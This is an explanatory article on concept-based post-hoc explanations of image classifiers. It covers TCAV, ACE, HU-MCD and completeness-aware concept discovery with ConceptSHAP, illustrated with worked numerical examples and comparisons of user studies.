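# Extracting Concepts for Post-Hoc Explanations When a Dataset Has No Concept Labels

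## Concept-based explanations and the labels they need

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties of the input that people recognise, such as a wheel in a photograph, a phrase in a review or a chemical group in a molecule. In this literature, any such property is called a concept. A concept can be present, absent or present to a degree, so *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1.

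The usual pixel-based explanation of an image classifier's output is a saliency map, which gives every pixel of a photograph a number for how strongly a small change in that pixel would move the class score. Bright areas of the map show where the score is most sensitive, but not which property of those areas matters. A bright patch on the side of a police van could stand for the lettering, the white paint or the edge of a door. A concept-based explanation identifies the property. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) studied a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. They found that the tyres and the police lettering were important when it classified police vans, and that the asphalt under the van was not.

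A saliency map also covers only a single picture. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, the reader still cannot tell how much ears matter to the class "cat", as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test what people learn from such maps, they wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption matched the picture. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions indicated whether it depended on the picture or on the words. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated the importance of picture and caption. Their ratings were correct 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.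 The workers saw no concept scores, so the experiment is evidence against saliency maps but does not show that people understand concepts any better.

Both kinds of explanation can be post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model after its training is over and leave it unchanged. Developers train a self-explaining model, by contrast, so that the explanation is part of how it predicts. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts concepts and then computes its output from them. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that post-hoc methods don't reduce a model's accuracy and are the only option when nobody can retrain it, but that the model may never have learned the concepts that the explanation mentions. They cite a comparison on bird photographs in which simple classifiers, fitted to the internal values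 of a standard network, recovered the birds' annotated attributes with 91% accuracy, against 97% for a network trained to predict those attributes. The standard network had therefore learned most of the information without being trained to predict the attributes. This doesn't show that it used that information to identify the species, and Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, repeat the warning that a classifier of this kind may detect a mere correlation.

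### Testing a concept that people supply

Much of the later work builds on Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a post-hoc method from Kim and colleagues. TCAV operates on activations, which are the vectors of numbers that one layer of a network computes for an input or part of one.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of counter-examples, usually random pictures, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped examples.

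The analyst now turns to photographs of zebras. For a photograph $x$, let $f(x)$ be its activation, let $h_k$ be the function by which the remaining layers turn an activation into the score of class $k$, and let $v_C$ be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C ,$$

the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves along the CAV. In an imaginary layer with only two numbers, take a CAV of (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −0.2), the sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.28, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. For another photograph the gradient might be (−0.3, 0.1), which gives −0.18, and there the same step lowers it. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs, $X_k$, for which the sensitivity is positive:

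$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|} .$$

If 40 of 50 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 40/50 = 0.8. Only the sign of each derivative matters, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. A score of 0.8 does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision or that 80% of the photographs contain stripes.

Any two sets of images, even random ones, will yield a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random counter-examples, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5, which they take to indicate a meaningless direction. In one layer of an image network, the test eliminated "dotted", which had a high score for zebras. The test does not remove all instability, because CAVs for the same concept can point in different directions when they are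 trained on different example sets. In the caption experiment, which had an approximate ground truth, the TCAV scores followed it closely.

### What the labels cost

TCAV needs concept labels, which mark whether a given concept is present in a given input. The classifier's training data does not need these labels, because the labeled examples can come from anywhere, and a few may be enough. Collecting them takes little work for everyday objects. Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

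Ghorbani and colleagues nevertheless saw a severe limit in the approach. One could test an unlimited number of concepts, and in some settings it is unclear what the candidates are. Somebody has to supply examples for each concept. People may also choose the wrong concepts and leave out one they didn't think of, such as arms.

How much work labelling takes depends on the subject. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes a collection of 11,788 bird photographs. Crowd workers answered 28 questions about each photograph, covering 312 yes-or-no attributes, which gives nearly 3.7 million values. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives a price of 1.2 cents for one image label from a worker on the same platform. If each question cost as much, one round of answers would cost about $4,000, so money alone does not stop anyone from labelling birds.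 But Wah and colleagues could take their attributes from an online tool for identifying species, and few subjects have such a list.

In medicine, lists of concepts exist, but annotators are scarce. Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *SkinCon*, note that datasets with concept labels are uncommon because choosing the concepts and marking them are both laborious. Two dermatologists agreed on 48 clinical terms, such as "plaque" and "erosion", and one dermatologist checked photographs against the list, which meant 155,040 judgements for the main set of 3,230 photographs. Other dermatologists, working independently, agreed with the labels 94% of the time. But only 22 of the 48 concepts occurred in at least 50 of the photographs, the minimum that Daneshjou and colleagues set for training a CAV, so the other 26 had too few examples to use. A later project, *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic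 Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026), produced a dataset five times as large without expanding the vocabulary. It merged clinicians' annotations with expert texts, which a language model mapped to the same set of terms.

General collections have the same shortage. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes Broden as a combination of five image datasets that already had detailed labels. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) reports that it contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concept classes, but a class needed only ten samples to be included. When *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) required 1,000 examples per concept, around 200 concepts were left. Existing labels can also be wrong. A manual check in *Hide and Seek* (2026) found incorrect labels for several concepts that an image-and-text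 model had appeared unable to express.

Even with more labelling, people may not think of every concept a network uses. *FaCT* (2025) compared human annotations with the concepts inside a network and found that the network consistently picked out grass, a helmet and a floral dress, none of which the annotations included. For a minivan, the network's concepts included windows and chassis, at a different level of detail from the annotators' parts. A TCAV analysis restricted to the annotated concepts would have missed all of these.

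### Extracting concepts without labels

TCAV uses pre-established concepts, which people choose and define before they examine the model. The alternative is to use extracted concepts, which an algorithm obtains from the inputs or the model's activations without concept labels. According to the survey by Poeta and colleagues, the choice depends on whether one can modify the model and whether one has annotated concepts. Someone who cannot modify the model and has no annotated concepts needs post-hoc extraction. The survey, which covers work up to July 2023, lists seven such methods. Five apply only to images, one to images and text, and one to video, but none apply to tables or graphs.

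Researchers divide the procedure in different ways. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, count two steps, the extraction of concepts and the estimation of their importance. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, a software library for language models, count four: split the model and collect activations, learn concepts from them, interpret the concepts, and estimate what each contributes to the predictions. Their users must also decide whether an activation should stand for a whole text or for a single token, a word or piece of a word. With that decision as a step of its own, any label-free method has five things to settle:

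1. It needs candidate units, the pieces of data that might exhibit a concept: image segments, phrases, columns of a table, nodes of a graph, or whole inputs.
2. It needs a representation of each unit as numbers, most often the unit's activation in a chosen layer.
3. It needs a way to group the units or to find patterns that recur among them.
4. It needs a score for how much each group matters to the model's predictions. The TCAV score can serve here, because step 3 now delivers the examples that people used to collect.
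5. It needs a meaning for each group, which a person supplies by looking at typical members, or which a language model proposes.

ACE, introduced by Ghorbani and colleagues, uses image segments, their activations, clusters and TCAV scores for these steps. Later steps depend on earlier ones. If the first step cuts a segment that is half tyre and half road, no later grouping will separate the two, and Ghorbani and colleagues concede that their results can be no better than the segmentation and clustering they start from. The fifth step still takes human work, since the extracted groups have no names and, as Lee and colleagues note, somebody has to inspect them by hand. But naming 20 groups takes only 20 decisions, compared with the 155,040 judgements in the dermatology collection.

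Some methods look for concepts by cutting the input into units, such as segments, phrases, columns or nodes. Readers can see these units directly in the data, but a concept can be no finer than its unit. Other methods look for concepts as directions in the activations. A direction is a vector like the CAV, except that an algorithm finds it without examples of any named concept. An input has the concept to the degree that its activation extends along the vector. With the direction (0.8, 0.6) from the zebra example, an activation of (2, 1) scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, while (−1, 1) scores −0.2. A direction can represent something without an outline, such as a colour cast over the whole picture. Users can't see a direction itself, so they interpret it through the inputs that score highest on it or through maps of where in an image it is strong, as Kůr and colleagues describe. A method can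 also combine the two approaches by cutting segments from images and then grouping them by their activations.

Poeta and colleagues observe that a clustering algorithm can run either on the activations of a finished model or during training, and that the second approach produces a self-explaining model. Techniques developed for one setting often work in the other. But groups formed during training describe the model trained with them and are not evidence about a different model already in use.

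A clustering algorithm returns clusters for any data, so we need a standard for rejecting bad ones. Ghorbani and colleagues thought "concept" was hard to define precisely, so they proposed three requirements instead. Meaningfulness requires that an example of a concept mean something on its own and that different people associate similar meanings with it. A segment showing a tyre meets this requirement, but a single pixel does not. Coherency requires that examples of one concept look alike and differ from examples of the others. Importance requires that the concept be necessary for predicting the class correctly.

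People can judge by eye whether a concept is meaningful and coherent, but its importance depends on the model, and a concept can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its segments can form a coherent cluster that anyone would recognise, even though asphalt was not important to the network. Conversely, a network may rely on a pattern for which people have no word, and a method that keeps only meaningful groups will leave that pattern out of the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues require an important concept to be necessary for the prediction, but the TCAV score they use to measure importance shows only whether the class score would rise with a little more of the concept. They did not claim that their list of requirements was complete, and it does not require that the concepts together fully account for a prediction.

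## Image segments grouped into concepts

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) takes a trained classifier and photographs of one class and returns groups of similar image segments, scoring each group by its importance to that class. Ghorbani and colleagues tried it on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the convolutional network Inception-V3. The layers of a convolutional network slide small filters across an image, and each layer combines information from a wider area than the one before.

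### ACE on the class "police van"

The analyst starts with 50 training photographs of police vans. TCAV works with as few as 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and most concepts recur across a class, so 50 photographs supplied enough examples. The SLIC algorithm divides each photograph into superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. It does this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture concepts of different sizes, from textures to parts such as a tyre to whole objects. SLIC has no information about vans, so some segments are meaningless and others contain several things. Ghorbani and colleagues accepted this because SLIC is fast and works at any resolution. Neural networks that outline meaningful regions take more computation, and most could not segment at several resolutions.

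Each photograph yields 145 segments, or up to 7,250 for the class. Inception-V3 accepts only images of a fixed size, so ACE resizes each segment without keeping its proportions and fills the empty area with grey. It then runs the segment through the network and records the activation in a late layer, "mixed_8". Earlier layers are better for comparing colours and textures and later ones for comparing objects, and "mixed_8" gave the best compromise. ACE uses the distance between two activations in place of a person's judgement of how alike the two segments look. Earlier research had found that such distances match human judgements well when the network was trained on a large image collection.

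The next step is k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k groups. It starts with k initial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves every centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and one group contained two tyre segments at (8, 1) and (9, 3) and a patch of grass at (4, 2). The centre is their mean, (7, 2). The tyres are 1.4 and 2.2 away from it and the grass is 3 away, so an analyst who keeps the two nearest segments drops the grass.

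Ghorbani and colleagues formed 25 groups and kept the 40 segments nearest to each centre. They reasoned that a distant segment is either meaningless or an example of something too rare to form its own group. They also dropped groups that came from only a few photographs, such as many pieces of the same lawn. With 50 photographs, a group survives if its segments come from more than 25 of them, if it has more than 50 segments from at least 13 photographs, or if it has more than 100 segments. (These sizes must refer to the group before trimming, since only 40 segments remain afterwards.)

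ACE then computes a TCAV score for each surviving group, and the groups with the highest scores count as the most important concepts. Many of the results were expected, but some were not. For the class "carousel", the lights ranked above the seats. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

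### Tests of ACE's concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency and meaningfulness in two experiments with 30 participants each. In the coherency experiment, participants saw six images per question and had to find the one that did not belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from the Broden collection. Participants found the intruder in 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled ones. These scores are too close to the maximum to rank the two sources, but they do show that ACE's segments formed recognisable groups.

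In the meaningfulness experiment, participants chose between four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the real concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They agreed less when describing it in one word, with an average of 56% using the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

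None of these questions involved the network's predictions, so a group like the asphalt under police vans could also do well on them. To test importance, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new photographs from the same 100 classes, cut them into segments and assigned each segment to its most similar concept. Adding only the five most important concepts brought accuracy to about 80% of its original level. When they removed those five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had got right.

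The removal result is hard to interpret because a convolutional network cannot process an image with a hole in it. Any removed segment has to be filled in, and the fill can itself affect the prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches and found that ResNet-50, another convolutional network, began to predict "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They also tested LIME, which scores regions of a single image by switching them on and off. Removing the regions LIME ranked highest changed the network's predictions about as fast as removing random regions. Jain and colleagues did not test ACE, and Ghorbani and colleagues did compare their ordering with a random and a reversed one. But Ghorbani and colleagues counted the concepts removed, not the pixels, so removing the top concepts could do more damage simply because they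 cover more of the image.

A further experiment placed segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among a thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The network could therefore often identify a class from scattered pieces, such as zebra skin or basketball jersey, without a whole body or court in the image.

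This is good evidence that the segments carry information the network can use, but weaker evidence that the network relies on it in ordinary photographs, where it can also use the ball, the hoop and the crowd. Ghorbani and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would use photographs of basketball without jerseys. "Jersey" is also their own interpretation of what the segments show. The segments may also contain numerals, bare arms or a particular shine of fabric, and the TCAV score applies to whatever they have in common.

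### Weaknesses of the procedure

ACE segments the images first, without using the model. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, object that the segments may therefore not be meaningful to the network. They also criticise the resizing and padding. A tyre stretched to a new shape on a grey background is unlike anything in the training data, and its original size is lost. Ignoring size can help ACE group similar objects, as when it put two car windows in the same concept even though one was twice as big as the other. But without size, we cannot find out whether the network treats a toy wheel and a lorry wheel differently.

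The grey itself can affect the activation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) identifies the fill value as a source of bias in ACE, which it compares with CRAFT, a method that cuts square patches and so needs no filler. Jain and colleagues measured the effect of fill colour on LIME. They generated explanations of ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. Across colours, the regions rated most important agreed barely more than random selections would. ACE compares activations from the same kind of network, so its groups may also depend on the fill colour, but whether they shift as much is an open question.

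Since k-means puts every segment in exactly one group, a piece of white door with police lettering counts as an example of either white paint or lettering, not both. A single concept can also end up in several groups. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes the three or the clustering had split one concept.

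ACE also discards most of its segments. With 25 groups of at most 40 segments, no more than 1,000 of the 7,250 (14%) reach the TCAV step. This makes the groups cleaner, which probably helped in the human experiments, but it also removes features that appear in only a few photographs, even when they decide the prediction there. ACE does not measure how much of the model's behaviour is lost as a result.

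The analyst sets the layer and the number of groups by hand. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, keeps the 50 photographs and three resolutions but defaults to the layer "mixed4c" and 10 groups. ACE has no criterion for choosing these settings, and different ones can produce different concepts for the same class.

This approach assumes that distances between activations track visual similarity, which is not true of every network. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020), which proposes a rival method, reports trying ACE on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and QuickDraw, a set of line drawings, with 3 to 15 segments and 5 to 25 groups. On CIFAR-10, the groups mixed background with unrelated parts of objects. On QuickDraw, SLIC mostly cut out empty space or a large chunk of the drawing, and only one of the concepts shown, for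 "ant", had any consistency. ACE may therefore not work as well on small networks or small images as it did on ImageNet.

### Segments from a trained segmentation model

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) addresses several of these weaknesses. Its method, HU-MCD, replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network trained on human-annotated masks to outline objects and their parts. The analyst needs no concept labels, but the results still depend on human judgement about what counts as a thing, because SAM learned from those masks. HU-MCD takes 400 photographs per class and uses SAM's finest division of each, ignoring any mask that covers less than 1% of the image.

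HU-MCD avoids grey filler by adapting layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) developed in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The image goes through the network together with a mask, a grid with 1s inside the segment and 0s elsewhere. Before each convolution, the procedure erases everything outside the segment. It then extends the segment's border outwards with averages of neighbouring values, because an abrupt drop to zero would trigger edge-detecting filters. The mask passes through the layer too, and a position in the output keeps a 1 if any of its inputs lay inside the segment.

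Near the end, the network averages its activations over all positions, and the procedure divides this average by the mean of the mask. For example, if four positions hold 4, 2, 0 and 0 and the mask is 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 1.5 and the mean of the mask is 0.5. The result is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, which is the average over the segment alone.

Balasubramanian and Feizi removed increasing portions of ImageNet photographs in random order and recorded the accuracy of ResNet-50. When they removed superpixels, accuracy averaged over all portions was 54% with layer masking, 42% with grey filler and 35% with black. When they removed small square patches, the averages were 58%, 24% and 18%. They also showed that the outline of a removed object can reveal what it was, as when a blacked-out region is shaped like sunglasses. The network relied less on such outlines with layer masking.

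Grobrügge and colleagues altered the procedure because SAM's masks fit objects so closely that padding the border of a tyre could blur away its shape. They apply the mask only after the first layer has processed the whole image. The filters in that layer cover 7 × 7 pixels, so a narrow band around the tyre still influences its activation. When a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it by the width of the filter, because a large piece of background would otherwise include the outline of the object in front of it. They concede that this solution is pragmatic but not flawless. The accuracy figures above are for the original procedure.

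HU-MCD takes its clustering and scoring from MCD, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues. Instead of k-means, it uses sparse subspace clustering, which groups activations that are combinations of a few others in the group. For example, the activations (1, 2) and (2, 1) are 1.4 apart, while (1, 2) and (3, 6) are 4.5 apart, so k-means, which groups by distance, would tend to pair (1, 2) with (2, 1). Subspace clustering would pair it with (3, 6), because (3, 6) is 3 × (1, 2). A concept can be a line, a plane or a space of more dimensions, so it can cover examples that vary in several ways. HU-MCD sets the number of concepts to the average number of segments per image, so that number is no longer arbitrary.

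The importance score changes as well. In the last layer before the output, a class score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. If $\phi$ is the activation and $w$ the weights, then

$$w \cdot \phi = \sum_{l} w \cdot \phi^{l} + w \cdot \phi^{\perp},$$

where $\phi^{l}$ is the part of the activation that belongs to concept $l$ and $\phi^{\perp}$ is the remainder that no concept covers. Take an activation of (3, 2, 1) and weights of (2, 1, −1), with a tyre concept covering the first number and a lettering concept the second. The tyre contributes 6, the lettering 2 and the remainder −1, for a total of 7. Unlike TCAV scores, these contributions show how strongly a concept counts, and they apply to a single photograph.

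The total is always correct, even for useless concepts, because the remainder includes whatever they miss. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore calculate what fraction of the squared length of the weights lies within the concepts. In the example this is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They call it a completeness score, although it does not test whether the concepts alone would reproduce the predictions. In their experiments they chose the number of concepts so that the score reached 0.5, which left half of the squared length in the remainder. The decomposition is exact only if every operation after the chosen layer is linear.

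### How people and networks responded to the new segments

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on ten ImageNet classes. Their study adapts a matching task from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020). Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose which of five candidate concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The 41 participants answered five questions per method. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

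| Measure | ACE | MCD | HU-MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region matched to the right concept | 42.9% | 31.2% | 70.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 45.7% | 50.3% | 67.1% |
| Recognisable and given a distinct description | 37.8% | 38.4% | 61.0% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

ACE's 43% here is far below the 99% in the intruder test. The two tests differ in their networks, classes and difficulty. Telling a van's window from its door and bumper requires concepts that are distinct within a class, which may not have been necessary in the intruder test. The 43% is therefore more useful to someone reading an explanation of a single class, who has to tell that class's concepts apart.

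HU-MCD and MCD share their clustering algorithm and scoring, so the gap between 70% and 31% probably comes from the segments and the masking. MCD treats each position in the network's final grid as a unit rather than segmenting the image, so its regions are blocky and cut across objects. The comparison with ACE is less informative about SAM, because HU-MCD and ACE differ in segmentation, masking, clustering and the number of groups. The study excluded participants who scored below 20%, which raises the averages somewhat.

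To test how well each method ranks concepts by importance, Grobrügge and colleagues removed and added concepts in 500 photographs and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, as Vielhaben and colleagues had recommended. HU-MCD did best at removal, and when concepts were added it matched or beat MCD, while ACE did little better than a random order. However, ACE was at a disadvantage because its TCAV scores rank concepts for a whole class, whereas the other two methods rank them for each photograph.

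HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" included human hands, presumably because people hold the frogs up for the camera. This is the same kind of discovery as the basketball jerseys, and SAM's clean outlines make it easier to see. But SAM outlines objects and their parts, and some concepts have no outline. *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a competing method based on directions in activation space, notes that HU-MCD typically finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes, such as military versus commercial aircraft. ACE's small superpixels were meant to capture textures and colours, so an analyst who switches to SAM gets clearer objects but may lose ACE's finest-grained concepts.

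## Searching for concepts that suffice to reproduce predictions

ACE ranks concepts one at a time and does not measure how much of the model's behaviour they leave out. An analyst could have ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still lack the one that most predictions depend on. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2019) therefore evaluates concepts as a set. It defines completeness as how accurately one can predict the class from the concepts alone, and searches for concepts that maximize it. MCD uses the same name for an unrelated score, which measures how much of a class's weights the concepts cover.

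### The concept score and the completeness score

A convolutional network already computes a separate activation for each of many overlapping regions of an image, so the method can use these regions as the parts of an input without segmenting the image. One layer of VGG-16, a common image classifier, produces 49 such activations, each covering a 164 × 164 pixel square of a 224 × 224 image. In a text, a part can be a run of consecutive words. Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the parts of an input $x$, and let $\phi(x_t)$ be the activation of part $t$, scaled to length 1. The $m$ concepts are vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ in the same space, also of length 1.

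The inner product $\phi(x_t) \cdot c_j$ measures how close part $t$ is to concept $j$. Yeh and colleagues treat a low value as a sign only that the part is not close to the concept, so they set every value below a threshold $\beta$ to zero. For each part this gives a list of $m$ numbers,

$$v_c(x_t) = \big(\mathrm{TH}(\phi(x_t) \cdot c_j,\ \beta)\big)_{j=1}^{m},$$

where $\mathrm{TH}$ stands for the threshold. They scale each list to length 1, and the lists for all $T$ parts together form the concept score $v_c(x)$. Suppose one patch has inner products of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 with three concepts, and the threshold is 0.2. The threshold changes the list to (0.3, 0.4, 0), which has length 0.5, so the patch contributes (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the concept score.

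A concept score usually contains fewer numbers than the activations it came from, so some information is gone. To find out whether the lost information matters for the prediction, Yeh and colleagues split the model $f$ at the chosen layer and call the remaining layers $h$. They then add a function $g$ that converts concept scores back into activations, which $h$ can process as usual. The completeness score is

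$$\eta_f(c_1, \dots, c_m) = \frac{\sup_g \mathbb{P}_{x,y \sim V}\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{\mathbb{P}_{x,y \sim V}\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}.$$

Here $V$ is a set of validation data, $y$ is the correct label of $x$, and $h_{y'}$ and $f_{y'}$ are the predicted probabilities of class $y'$. Each $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest probability, so each $\mathbb{P}$ is an accuracy. The $\sup_g$ means that the numerator uses the best accuracy any $g$ could reach, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If accuracy is 10% for random guessing, 90% for the model, and 74% for the best recovery from concepts, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80.

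Nobody can try every possible $g$, so Yeh and colleagues train one, a small network with 500 hidden units. The result may be lower than the true value. They keep $h$ fixed instead of training a new classifier on the concept scores, so that the measure depends on the architecture and weights of the model they want to explain. This also saves computation.

The formula compares two accuracies, so it can miss disagreement between the predictions themselves. If the model errs on 10% of inputs and the recovered predictions err on a different 10%, completeness is 1 although the two disagree on a fifth of the data. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues avoid this in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) by using the model's own prediction as $y$. They point out that one can learn how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions without knowing whether the applicant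 repaid the loan.

Feng and colleagues show that when a single concept and the prediction are both yes-or-no, one can calculate the recovery accuracy without training $g$. Suppose half of all images contain stripes, and a model predicts "zebra" for 90% of those and 20% of the others. The best rule guesses "zebra" exactly when there are stripes, which matches the model on 90% of images with stripes and 80% of those without, or 85% overall. Completeness is then (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

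Feng and colleagues contrast this measure of sufficiency with TCAV. They prove that, under restrictive assumptions, a version of TCAV measures necessity, meaning how consistently the concept is present when the model predicts the class. "Cheetah" is sufficient for the class "cat family" but not necessary, since lions are also in the cat family.

### Learning a complete set of concepts

The completeness score applies to any set of concept vectors, including CAVs trained on labelled examples. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, suggest computing it for a hand-labelled set and labelling more concepts if the result is too low. Without labels, Yeh and colleagues use the score as a training target. They leave the model unchanged and adjust the concept vectors and $g$ together by gradient descent to maximise

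$$\log \mathbb{P}\big[h_y(g(v_c(x)))\big] + R(c).$$

The first term increases with the probability that the recovered prediction gives to the correct label. It stands in for accuracy, which changes in jumps and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The second term is a regulariser, an addition that steers the search towards concepts that people are more likely to understand:

$$R(c) = \lambda_1 \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{x_t \in T_{c_k}} \phi(x_t) \cdot c_k}{mK} - \lambda_2 \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k}{m(m-1)}.$$

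$T_{c_k}$ is the set of the $K$ training parts closest to concept $k$. The first fraction is the average closeness of the concepts to these parts. Raising it pulls each concept towards a group of examples that a person can look at. The second fraction is the average inner product between different concepts. Subtracting it pushes the concepts apart, so the search does not return several copies of one concept. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each effect.

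For instance, if two concepts have two nearest parts each, with closeness values of 0.9 and 0.7 for one concept and 0.8 and 0.6 for the other, the average closeness is 0.75. If the concepts have an inner product of 0.2 and both weights are 0.1, then $R$ is 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.055.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older, simpler alternative. It finds the directions along which the activations vary most, which also allow the most accurate reconstruction of the activations. Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA maximises a variant of completeness, but only under conditions they call extremely stringent. In a deep network, a small error in a reconstructed activation can change the prediction, while a large error may not.

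The analyst must still choose the layer, the number of concepts, the threshold, the two weights and the form of $g$. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the revised paper, objected that the advice for choosing a layer was to move back from the output until the user is happy with one. The weights appear to matter less, at least on the synthetic images described below, where completeness stayed above 0.93 when Yeh and colleagues varied each weight between 0.05 and 0.3.

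### XOR and the importance of a single concept

Yeh and colleagues use XOR ("exclusive or") to show that a model can depend on a concept that is uninformative on its own. Suppose three concepts, A, B and C, are each present in a random half of the inputs, and a model outputs their XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Knowing all three is enough to predict the output with certainty, so their completeness is 1. Someone who knows only that A is present and B is absent has to guess, because the output is 1 without C and 0 with it. Any one or two of the concepts therefore have a completeness of 0.

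TCAV misses these concepts as well. The model outputs 1 when the input contains A alone, B alone, C alone, or all three. Suppose the score for output 1 changes smoothly as A goes from absent to present. Then a little more of A raises the score if the input contains A alone or all three concepts, and lowers it if the input contains only B or only C. The TCAV score of A is therefore 2/4 = 0.5, which counts as meaningless under Kim and colleagues' significance test, even though the model's output depends on A for every input.

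A NeurIPS reviewer called the example more pathological than typical, since some of a model's concepts usually give partial information about its output. The reviewer also wondered whether the search could succeed in such a case. Finding A and B brings no improvement until C is also found, so gradient descent has little signal to guide it.

To divide credit within a set, Yeh and colleagues define ConceptSHAP. It adapts the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. The importance of concept $c_i$ in the full set $C_S$ is

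$$s_i(\eta) = \sum_{S \subseteq C_S \setminus c_i} \frac{(m - |S| - 1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

The sum covers every subset $S$ of the other concepts, and $|S|$ is the number of concepts in it. The bracket is the gain in completeness when $c_i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $c_i$ in a random ordering of the concepts.

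In the XOR example, A can join four subsets of the other concepts. Adding A to the empty set, to B alone or to C alone doesn't raise completeness. Adding A to B and C together raises it from 0 to 1, and this case has weight 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3. ConceptSHAP for A is therefore 1/3, and B and C get the same value by symmetry. The three values sum to 1 because Shapley values always sum to the completeness of the full set.

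Removing one concept at a time would also show that A matters here, but it fails when concepts duplicate each other. If either of two identical concepts suffices alone, removing one has no effect, so both appear unimportant. ConceptSHAP gives each a score of 1/2, which still understates the importance of a concept that the search has split into copies.

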